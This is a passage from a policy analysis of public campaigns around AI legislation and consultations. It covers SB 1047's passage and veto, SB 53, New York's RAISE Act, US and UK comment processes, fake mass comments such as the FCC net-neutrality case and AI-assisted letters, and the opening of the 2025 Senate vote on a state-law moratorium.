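The whistleblower protections have the best-documented origin. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that the committee recommended expanding them shortly after more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter asking for such protection. Committee staff opened their analysis of the bill with a passage from the letter. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told The Markup that she had helped add the protections because insiders felt muzzled by non-disclosure agreements. Of all the outside messages about SB 1047, this letter is the most likely to have changed the text. OpenAI's treatment of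 departing staff was also in the news that month, however, so the letter was only part of the cause.

### The opponents' summer campaign

Opposition became much more visible after the Senate vote. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, circulated a letter against the bill. The Markup reports that more than 130 founders signed the letter, while ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports over 140 companies. The two figures may describe the same letter at different dates, or the same signatures counted by founder in one case and by company in the other.

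Opponents also ran a website called Stop SB 1047, which offered visitors a form letter to send. From the New World, a newsletter that campaigned against the bill, mentions an "opposition landing site" that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in the same weeks, which may be the same site. Nobody seems to have published how many letters people sent through Stop SB 1047. This is the largest gap in the record on the opponents' side, because the form letter was their closest equivalent to the supporters' mass calls.

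The founders' letter warned that software developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener rejected this. The bill required developers to report on their testing to the state, and the crime was perjury, a deliberate lie in those reports. In a public letter, Wiener accused Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" (Fortune, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 that company officers would have to swear to inherently imprecise estimates, such as the size of harms a model might enable, and might face prosecution for leaving one out.

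The founders had overstated a real problem. Kohler and Klaus, who are broadly sympathetic to the bill's aims, list the perjury penalties among the "arguably extraneous" provisions that drew heavy criticism to its first version.

### The Appropriations deadline and the floor votes

On August 15 the bill came before the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides on costly bills in one batch, without further testimony. Supporters circulated an appeal asking Californians to email and phone the chair, Buffy Wicks, and the vice-chair, Kate Sanchez, to urge the committee to pass the bill without weakening it. The organisers supplied email templates, recommended calling on August 13 or 14, and said this would all take five minutes at most. They do not seem to have published a count of the calls or emails.

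Few of the callers could have been constituents of either member. Each of the 80 Assembly members represents about 490,000 people, so if the callers were spread evenly across the state, one in 80 would have lived in Wicks's district. The actual share in her district was probably higher, since Wicks represents Berkeley, where several AI safety organisations have offices.

The committee passed the bill but amended it substantially, so supporters got only part of what they had asked for. Industry had asked for many of the changes. Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, had offered its support in return for several amendments, including the removal of a proposed state agency called the Frontier Model Division. Wiener had already told an audience at Y Combinator that he was open to dropping the agency. Friedland (2024), in a policy newsletter from Georgetown University, attributes the bill's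 significant changes since its introduction to industry feedback and says that they won over Anthropic and Musk. After the August amendments, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

At this stage, a company with a short list of specific requests did better than callers who wanted no changes. The calls may still have helped the bill survive the committee. Appropriations committees often let controversial bills die, and a large number of calls might have made that look riskier. But two Assembly committees and nearly the whole Senate had already backed the bill, and that support is enough to explain its survival.

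Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives, including Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, wrote to the governor opposing the bill on the day of the committee's decision. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas. They praised the amendments and said they would support the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, but asked that the legislature not approve the bill.

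Rivas voted for it anyway, and so did Wicks. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 votes in favour when the Assembly passed the bill on August 28. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, gives 49–15, perhaps because one member added a vote after the roll call. The Senate then approved the amended bill 29–9. Since its 32–1 vote in May, the bill had lost three supporters and gained eight opponents, so the summer campaign against it may have swayed some senators, but too few to stop it.

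The bill would probably have passed without constituents' calls. Democrats held more than three-quarters of the seats in both chambers, and a well-known Democrat had written the bill. It needed 41 votes in the Assembly and had seven or eight to spare. If constituents had phoned all 80 members, and each had responded like the legislators in the Michigan experiment, the calls would have added nearly ten votes, enough to cover that margin. But the known appeal targeted only two committee leaders, and the Michigan effect should be smaller for a bill that was in the news every week.

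### The governor's month to decide

Governor Gavin Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto the bill, and supporters now aimed their whole effort at one office. The SB 1047 coalition gave individuals five things to do:

- post a message to Newsom on Twitter, with suggested wording;
- phone the governor's office and read from a short script, which praised Newsom's record on climate change and marriage equality;
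- sign a petition;
- fill in the governor's web form, choosing SB 1047 from a menu and "Pro" as the stance;
- email a letter as a PDF, mentioning the town they lived in.

The web form recorded each sender's position along with the bill, which many congressional offices have trouble doing. Newsom's staff could therefore have counted exactly how many web messages supported or opposed the bill. If they did, they do not appear to have released the count.

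The coalition offered no template for the letter because it believed letters work best when each one is unique. An employee of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggested that supporters also draft letters for five friends or relatives, based on what they knew of each person, and send each of them a finished PDF to forward. Such a letter would look personalised to the governor's staff, although its sender had written none of it. The employee thought it highly unlikely that anyone would read the letters in detail.

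Some supporters doubted the instructions to email letters as PDFs. According to the governor's contact page, the office could not receive email attachments, but the organisers said the office itself had asked for PDFs. One critic warned against letters from outside California, because politicians can use pressure from outsiders to show voters that they stand up to it. The organiser said there was reason to think this would not happen in this case. Supporters abroad did write, including one in New Zealand, so an unknown share of the letters came from people who could not vote for Newsom.

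After the veto, the sponsors announced that over 4,000 supporters had called the governor's office in September and over 7,000 had signed a petition run by the advocacy group Accountable Tech. They didn't explain how they had counted the callers. The coalition's own page listed only the office's public number, so the total must come from something else, such as callers' own reports or a calling tool that logged connections. A separate Change.org petition, *Governor Newsom*, opened on September 6 and had 154 signatures at one count.

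Four thousand calls in a month is about 190 per working day, which would be hard for a small phone team to miss. But even if every caller lived in California, they made up only about one in 10,000 residents, a tenth of the share who emailed their legislators in the New Hampshire experiment.

The opponents' published numbers were far smaller. *Open Letter*, an appeal for a veto, listed 228 signatories in mid-September, but four names appear twice, which leaves at most 224 people. They included Yann LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI researcher, and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded Databricks, but also six people from one startup, Kindo, and the president of a French Linux club. Many added a note to the governor. Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research wrote that the company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. A governor can learn something specific about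 jobs and taxes from a note like that, but not from a call script.

R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* has eight signatories, including the Bay Area Council and NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies. Supporters of the bill also wrote open letters, and its sponsors counted more than 120 employees of leading AI companies and more than 180 artists as supporters.

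By signatures alone, supporters outnumbered opponents by about 30 to one. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

### Explanations for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Instead, it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. He also warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

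Newsom had been more candid about the process a few days earlier. The Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* quotes him as saying that, with a bill like this, "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He almost certainly did not mean the sponsors' 4,000 callers, who reached a phone line answered by staff or a recording. The same article describes him backstage at a conference in mid-September, listening to two leaders in the field argue for and against signing. His remark is good evidence that a conversation could influence his decision, and it suggests that access to him mattered more than the number of calls.

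Several of the bill's supporters have named the people they think had that access. *Astral Codex Ten*, relying on anonymous sources in the campaign for the bill, points first to Ron Conway, a technology investor who helped organise Silicon Valley against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and gave $200,000 to the cause. It also names the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, adds that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and confidant of the governor. Both articles blame Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, who represents San Francisco and called the bill "ill informed". Friedland, who has no obvious stake in the question, reports more cautiously that observers saw lobbying and opposition from prominent members of Congress as key factors.

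These accounts establish that the bill's opponents had access to Newsom and that he had reasons to listen. None of them includes a record of what anyone said to him, and some details do not fit a simple explanation based on money. Conway had invested in both OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and Anthropic, which came round to it, and even *Astral Codex Ten* admits that it does not fully understand his motive. The Los Angeles Times reports that Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, but that sum also covered dozens of other policies. In the same year, Newsom signed a bill restricting addictive social media feeds for children, over the objections of trade groups that represent both companies.

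Any explanation needs to include the fact that Newsom already leaned against what the September campaign wanted. At an AI symposium in May, four months before the calls began, he warned that California could put itself "in a perilous position" if it over-regulated.

Newsom is unlikely to have vetoed SB 1047 out of ignorance of public opinion. The sponsors cited a poll in which 77 percent of California voters supported the bill, and opponents published one with hostile wording. According to *Astral Codex Ten*, the two sides then agreed on neutral wording and found 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against. Butler and Nickerson's experiment in New Mexico suggests that legislators often follow district polls once they see them, but Newsom evidently did not on this bill. Since a 37-point lead did not persuade him to sign, 4,000 calls making the same point probably would not have either.

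### The case against the bill on its merits

It is also possible that Newsom found the opponents' arguments convincing. Many of them did not depend on anyone's donations.

One argument against SB 1047 was that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves. NVCA (2024), the national trade body for venture capital, argued that the bill exposed developers to liability when others misused their models, and would discourage them from building tools to defend against dangerous models made elsewhere. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor who signed the letter urging a veto, said, "Regulate use cases." Newsom made a similar point about high-risk settings in his veto message. *Astral Codex Ten* calls the message insincere, because no one on either side had wanted stricter rules for small models. That criticism is fair for the passage on small models, but opponents had been making the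 argument about uses for months. Supporters replied that rules on use cannot stop a terrorist who modifies a published model, since terrorists ignore such rules.

Lofgren and Eshoo, who had worked on AI in Congress for years, argued that the tests and standards developers would need in order to comply barely existed, and that researchers disagreed even about definitions. They also doubted that the bill would prevent attacks, because a model published in another state would reach California over the internet. They preferred federal controls on the physical materials for weapons. Supporters answered that most leading developers had already promised the White House to do this kind of testing, and Anthropic warned that serious misuse might be only one to three years away.

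The privacy committee backed the bill but acknowledged a technical flaw in it. Under the June version, the original developer remained responsible for a model after someone else fine-tuned it (trained it further), unless the extra training was very large. Committee staff noted that a model's behaviour can start to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text, which is about one 65-millionth of the 13 trillion reportedly used in GPT-4's original training. They wrote that it was "not clear" whether a developer could guarantee safety against such changes. Their remedy was to let regulators adjust the threshold later.

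Some of the opposing arguments were weaker, including Andreessen Horowitz's claim that startups would soon fall under the bill. The firm cited at least three existing models that exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. Companies such as Google and Meta had trained those models from scratch, and none was near the bill's threshold of 10^26 for new models. The firm had a stronger argument that a shutdown order against one large developer could cut off every startup that relied on its model.

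Kohler and Klaus point out that ordinary negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care not to harm others, so the final bill mostly clarified an existing duty. That makes the predictions of ruin look exaggerated, but it also means a veto would lose less.

No one can cleanly separate the merits of the case against SB 1047 from the lobbying, since investors and members of Congress made these arguments to the governor. But the case was respectable enough that a governor wary of over-regulation, hearing it from allies, could have vetoed the bill without any thought of donations.

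### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener on the same subject. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state (California Legislature, 2025). It also protects whistleblowers and revives the plan for CalCompute. SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, although some supporters of the earlier bill had warned the industry after the veto that the next one would be harsher.

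| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
| Chamber of Commerce coalition | Opposed | Opposed unless amended (July 2025) |
| First Senate floor vote | 32–1 | 37–0 |
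| Published contact counts | Over 4,000 callers and 7,000 petition signatures | None known |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed |

SB 53 differed from SB 1047 in its text and had fewer outright opponents. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named only two, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, compared with 19 organisations at the same stage of SB 1047. In its September analysis, the committee said that lawmakers had since revised SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

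Newsom also had an expert report to rely on. After the veto, he convened a working group on the most advanced models, which published its final report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener's office notes that one of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who had been among the most prominent critics of SB 1047. Signing a bill that followed such a report was much less politically risky than signing SB 1047 would have been.

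New York's RAISE Act, which also sets safety and incident-reporting rules for the largest developers, passed the legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. As with SB 53, neither side seems to have published a total for calls, messages or signatures. Groups tend to publish totals after large campaigns, so constituents probably contacted officials less than they did about SB 1047, but the difference could be small.

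The calls' effect on these three bills could have been positive, negative or zero. The governor vetoed SB 1047, which drew thousands of recorded calls, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law. Calls may do harm, but a more likely explanation is that campaigns ask for them when they fear losing. SB 1047's sponsors needed as many callers as possible because Newsom was wavering, whereas SB 53 had less opposition to overcome. The duties, the industry's positions and the expert advice all changed between SB 1047 and SB 53, and the RAISE Act involved a different state and governor. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of calls from at least that many competing causes. A fair test would need similar bills, before similar governors, that differed mainly in how many people called.

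The calls could also have had a delayed effect. After the veto, the sponsors asked supporters to express their disappointment publicly so that policymakers would take it into account on future bills. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced the expert group and promised to work with the legislature on the issue the following year, perhaps because he expected such criticism. If public pressure helped produce those promises, the September callers contributed something to SB 53. But Newsom had also heard from unions, actors and AI researchers who wanted a law, and had said repeatedly that the state should address the technology's more extreme risks, so the promises would make sense even if nobody had called.

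## Public comments on AI policy and the problem of fabricated messages

People who called about SB 1047 wanted the governor to sign or veto it, and each call added to one side of a tally. A government body that formally asks for public comments on AI is instead looking for arguments and information, and it has no duty to side with the majority. Three official inquiries in the United States and Britain between 2023 and 2025 still drew about 32,000 comments, and most of the individuals who wrote were worried about copyright.

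### What an agency has to do with a comment

If a US federal agency ignores a serious objection to a draft rule, a court may strike the rule down. Suppose an agency proposes a test for AI in medical devices, and one hospital says the test requires data no hospital keeps. The agency has to change the test or explain why the hospital is wrong. If 10,000 people write only that they dislike the rule, the agency can answer them all in one paragraph.

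Agencies often respond to public comments without changing the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments, including many they reject, to build a record that will hold up in court.

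Research on who influences rules is mixed. Early studies found little sign that businesses had an advantage. Later work with more data found that businesses have disproportionate influence and that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments. Mass-comment campaigns seem to have little measurable effect on final rules. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

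Tran and colleagues also examined 40 federal requests for comment related to AI, which had drawn 13,698 comments. They discarded 10,452 as too short to be substantive, about 80 percent of them from individuals, and analysed 2,664 after further exclusions. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This counts against the theory that AI companies win by overwhelming agencies with technical studies, although the researchers measured only what commenters cited, not how agencies used it.

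The largest AI consultations were not about draft rules, so this duty to consider comments did not apply. Who responds depends heavily on how a government asks. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares AI consultations in three countries and finds that individuals made up 74 percent of respondents in one, 36 percent in Australia and 1.4 percent (a single person) in the third.

### The US AI Action Plan

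On February 6, 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what an AI Action Plan should contain. The plan's stated aims were to sustain American dominance in AI and to spare companies unnecessarily burdensome requirements. The official archive, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to…*, holds the 10,068 responses that remained after officials removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions. Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments* (2025) appeared six days after the deadline, and its lower figure was probably an incomplete count.

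The White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) presents the "huge volume" of comments as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI. According to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the Washington think tank IFP, individuals sent 9,313 of the comments, or 93 percent. About 95 percent of these concerned copyright, and many focused on the harm to artists. IFP judged more than 90 percent to be extremely short, negative and without substance, and around 40 percent were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym.

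An official can use a good argument from an anonymous comment without knowing who wrote it. But 3,700 comments without real names could have come from 3,700 people or from far fewer, so they are weak evidence of how many Americans hold a view.

The finished plan, published on July 23, 2025, does not mention copyright. *AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, points out that nearly all the individual commenters had raised it. In a speech announcing the plan, President Trump argued that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it inhibits innovation.

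The administration later took a clearer position in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress published in March. The framework states the administration's belief that training AI models on copyrighted material does not break copyright law. It acknowledges that others disagree and asks Congress to leave the question to the courts. For creators, it suggests that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate payment collectively without antitrust liability, though without requiring AI companies to buy licences. It also suggests federal protection against unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness.

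Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used software to identify the main topics in the comments and in the plan. They conclude that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and that individuals' concerns about AI's effect on life got less space. Their finding fits the record on copyright, but it doesn't show that companies' comments shaped the plan. The administration had set its direction in an executive order before it asked for comments, and companies that liked the direction would naturally have written to support it.

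Many of the organisations that commented wanted training for workers and more energy for data centres, and the plan includes both. Many also wanted a national privacy law, guidance on copyright or limits on high-risk uses, but the plan has little or nothing on these. The plan also attacks "woke AI", which was a priority for only a few of them. Here too, the simplest explanation is that the White House used the comments that suited its existing aims.

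### The UK consultation on copyright and AI

Britain offers a better test, because its government asked people to choose between specific options and said which one it preferred. The consultation ran from December 17, 2024 to February 25, 2025, and was mainly about whether AI developers may copy protected works for training without permission. The government's preferred option was to allow this unless the rights holder opted out.

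The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a final total of 11,520 responses, with 10,110 submitted through an online survey and 1,410 by email. The government's earlier *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) reports which options the online respondents supported.

| Option | Online respondents in favour | Result by March 2026 |
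|---|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% | Not adopted |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% | In force for now |
| Allow copying unless the rights holder opts out | 3% | No longer the government's preference |
| Allow copying with no opt-out | 0.5% | Not adopted |

Over 3,000 of the responses, which the government describes as just under a third, followed templates that campaigners had distributed. The templates don't explain the lopsided result, because even if every template response had come through the survey and backed compulsory licensing, more than 80 percent of the remaining survey responses would still be in favour.

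Self-selection is a bigger problem. Individual creators had their incomes at stake and responded in large numbers, while people who use chatbots at work had little reason to fill in a survey about copyright. The government acknowledged that the large response from creators partly explains the split, so the 88 percent is not a reliable measure of British public opinion.

In March 2026 the government dropped its preference for the opt-out and cited "the strong views from the consultation" among its reasons. Few campaigns over AI bills have such direct evidence of influence. The government also cited gaps in the evidence and fast-changing technology, and it was under pressure from Parliament, where copyright became a major subject of debate while the consultation was open. The resulting law required the government to report on each option. Support for the opt-out was weak elsewhere too, since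 some AI developers and researchers thought it stricter than the rules abroad.

The respondents blocked the proposal they disliked, but the government did not adopt their preferred alternative. According to *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the law is essentially unchanged, so copying protected works in Britain for commercial AI training still requires a licence. Creators' main complaint is that they can't tell who has copied what, and the government has promised only to work on best practice in this area. It repeated that promise in August 2026 in reply to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asked for a legal duty to disclose training data and had 10,463 signatures at one count.

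By October the government had still not set out what regulation it planned. In the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026), Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, asked the responsible minister which department was now in charge and when a consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, would begin.

The US Copyright Office had received a similar number of comments, 10,371, in an AI inquiry it opened in August 2023. IPWatchdog's *Using AI to Analyze the Sentiment of Public Comments* (2025) reports that no one had published a summary of the main points because there were too many comments.

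### Eighteen million fake comments

All of these totals depend on the assumption that the people named on the comments sent them. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Arbel (2021) describes the findings for the Associated Press in *New York Attorney General*.

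Fake comments supported both sides. Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal, or about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments against repeal. Investigators never identified the source of another 1.6 million against repeal, many of which had addresses outside the United States.

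The industry campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. It had hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketing. These companies copied names and addresses they already held and reported that the people had agreed to join the campaign. One used details from a data breach. This kind of fraud gets past the usual check in a congressional office because the named sender exists and may well live in the district.

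Internal documents showed that organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The FCC repealed the rules, but the chairman had planned to do so before the comments arrived. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, and the New York Attorney General later secured $615,000 from three others. The broadband companies paid nothing, because investigators found no evidence that they had direct knowledge of the fraud.

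These fakes were easy to spot because so many repeated the same text. Only 6 percent of the comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38 percent of the total. A language model can avoid this repetition by writing a different message for every name, for well under a cent each.

### AI-written letters to state legislators

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators' offices would treat AI-written letters differently from human-written ones. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six subjects, including gun control, health care and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, then the leading language model, on these letters and had it write more. They then emailed 32,398 letters, randomly chosen to be human-written or AI-written, to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic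 engagement* describes the method.

Legislators answered 17.3 percent of the human letters and 15.4 percent of the AI letters, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. With so many emails, the two-point gap is probably not due to chance, but it is small. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health care. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the reply rate was about four points lower for the AI letters.

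Some letters contained mistakes that revealed an AI had written them. One began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter," which made at least one legislator suspicious. Current models rarely make mistakes like that, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

Headlines about the experiment tend to leave out the fact that students wrote the human letters for the study, so neither set of letters came from constituents. Kreps and Kriner therefore showed that offices can hardly distinguish AI prose from human prose, but they did not compare real constituents with invented ones. A reply is often a standard letter, and it does not show that the message affected anyone's vote.

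### CiviClick and the Southern California air rule

The best-known recent dispute over authenticity concerns gas appliances. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District considered two rules that would have added fees to new gas appliances, starting at $100 for furnaces and $50 for water heaters. The district regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. An item on the board's agenda typically draws a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 opposing messages through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

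The Los Angeles Times uncovered the campaign through public records, in an article that also appeared in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The district's cybersecurity team had grown suspicious and contacted a small sample of the senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about theirs.

Three disowned messages justify an investigation, but they don't show how common the problem was. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample, the share of unauthorised messages could plausibly range from about 15 to 95 percent. They may not have been typical, since a person who learns that a stranger has used their name has more reason to reply. The district said it had too few replies to draw a firm conclusion.

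CiviClick did not respond to the newspaper's repeated requests for comment. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had earlier told a trade publication that the company contacted more than half a million people in the region from its "database of advocates". If so, about 4 percent of them took part, which is possible for a genuine campaign. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said in a statement that it had informed residents about the rules' cost and made it easy for them to tell the board what they thought. He did not say who had paid for it.

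The reporting doesn't establish what AI did, although the article's headline attributes the messages to AI. CiviClick's tools can help a supporter write a custom letter. A letter drafted by software still expresses a real constituent's view if that person approved it, but sending a letter in the name of someone who never saw it is fraud, even if a human wrote it.

The effect on the vote is also uncertain. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced it, but the board was under other pressure. Klink counted nearly 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents, and the local US attorney had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Two members would have had to switch sides to reverse the outcome, and nobody has shown whether the emails swayed that many.

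CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate astroturfing, which is organised contact made to look like the unprompted views of citizens. It also describes emails sent to the Bay Area's air board through Speak4, another platform with AI features. The Bay Area Council, a business group that had also urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, created the coalition behind those emails. The FCC and air-quality campaigns did not concern AI bills, but the same methods would work on one.

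### How offices are responding

The British government promised that a human would read every response it received on copyright, without using AI. About 80 officials did the work, reading roughly 144 responses each. Few legislators' offices could do the same. Two people handling an office's correspondence would each have to read 5,760 messages to handle the same volume.

Congress is using AI with little supervision. A Washington Post investigation from August 2026, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, found staff using chatbots to sort constituent mail, among many other tasks. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half are in use. House rules let staff draft replies with a chatbot but forbid them to enter constituents' information. Most staff told the newspaper that they didn't know the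 rules, and nobody could name a case in which the rules had been enforced.

Under those rules, a chatbot can summarise the arguments in the messages but can't check whether the senders are real or live in the district, because that requires their names and addresses.

AI models are fairly good at reading comments, but people still need to check their work. Tran and colleagues used one of Google's Gemini models to find sentences that cited evidence. It found about 90 percent of them, but about 18 percent of the sentences it picked did not cite evidence. For the harder task of classifying obscure sources, they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and kept only the half of its answers that it rated as high-confidence. They checked 623 of those answers and found that 620 were right. People had to classify the sources in the other half.

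AI could also help offices reply to constituents. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* summarises experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, which suggest that AI can increase constituents' trust by making replies more personal and responsive. An office that replied faster would still not know which of the original messages were genuine.

Software that detects AI-written text can flag as many messages written by people as by AI, even when it is fairly accurate. Kreps and Kriner cite accuracy of close to 90 percent. If an office received 1,000 messages and AI had written 100 of them, a detector that was right 90 percent of the time on both kinds would flag 90 AI messages and 90 human ones.

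Many of the comments that a detector flagged as AI-written would still come from real people. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* cites a study of 84 cases in which AI-assisted submissions strained government services. In nearly nine out of ten, a person had sent a text that a model drafted. In Sydney, a go-kart track asked its supporters to back a planning application, and they used AI to help make 3,682 submissions, compared with the city's previous record of 800. A detector might have flagged many of these, but nothing in the account suggests that the supporters were fabricated.

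RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that promotes new democratic methods, wants five to ten House offices to volunteer for a trial of software that would group people by their pattern of opinions. The software would then look for positions that appeal to several groups that usually disagree. Ten thousand letters making the same point would count as one view from one group, so a campaign would gain nothing by sending more.

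This would weaken mass campaigns, but it does not suit ordinary mail. The software needs each person's opinion on many questions to place people in groups, and an email about an AI bill usually contains only one. The method works better for online discussions and surveys. It also needs identity checks, as RadicalxChange acknowledges, because a language model can invent a thousand people with varied opinions as easily as a thousand who agree.

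As messages become easier to produce, an office learns less from how many it receives. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on district polls and town meetings. Visits are the hardest form of contact to fake, since a real person has to turn up. Calls are more informative than emails because they still take a caller's time, but software can now hold a phone conversation, so this advantage may not last. More demanding checks would also make it harder to contact Congress, which many people already find too difficult or time-consuming.

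Checking a sample would burden constituents less than making every sender prove their identity. Staff could pick senders at random and phone them on numbers from another source, since a fraudulent campaign might supply false ones. With 100 answers, an office could estimate the share of fabricated messages to within about ten percentage points, whether the campaign had sent 2,000 or 200,000. People who never answer would still leave some doubt, but far less than the air district had with five replies.

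## The 2025 Senate vote against the federal moratorium on state AI laws

On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Some organisers credited ordinary people who had phoned their senators. The order of events suggests that the callers played a smaller role, because the senator whose change of mind mattered most had already opposed the moratorium in May and had other reasons to return to that position. No senator's office seems to have published a count of the calls and emails it received about the moratorium. The campaigns against it published several totals, ranging from 3,000 people to more than 100,000.

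### The provision and its place in the budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a national pause on state AI laws in 2024. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing on May 8, 2025. House Republicans then put a ten-year version into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's main legislation that year, a package of tax and spending cuts. The House passed the bill by a single vote on May 22 (All Rise News, *Beyond Musk, Senators face another budget bill foe*). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, wrote on June 3 that she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had.

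Putting the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill meant it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where the vice president can break a tie. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. But the Byrd rule keeps provisions that have no direct effect on the budget out of reconciliation bills. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, judges which provisions qualify.

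The House version was a plain nationwide ban, which was unlikely to pass that test, so Cruz tied the ban to federal money, first to the government's $42 billion programme for extending broadband to places that lack it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, argues that this version would still have bound every state, whether or not it took the money. After the parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz narrowed the condition to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. States that wanted a share would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws.

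Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said that a loophole still put the whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Cruz's side described the $500 million fund as optional. Divided equally among 50 states, that fund is only $10 million each, and California could easily give that up to keep its AI laws. The broadband programme is worth about $840 million per state, which few governors could turn down. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concludes that linking the moratorium to broadband funding backfired, because opponents could warn rural states about their internet funding as well as their AI laws.

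The parliamentarian eventually allowed the narrower version, so opponents needed a majority to pass an amendment removing it. They could offer one during the "vote-a-rama", a session in which senators propose any number of amendments to a budget bill and vote on them one after another. This one began on the morning of June 30 and lasted 27 hours, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

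### The case for one national rule

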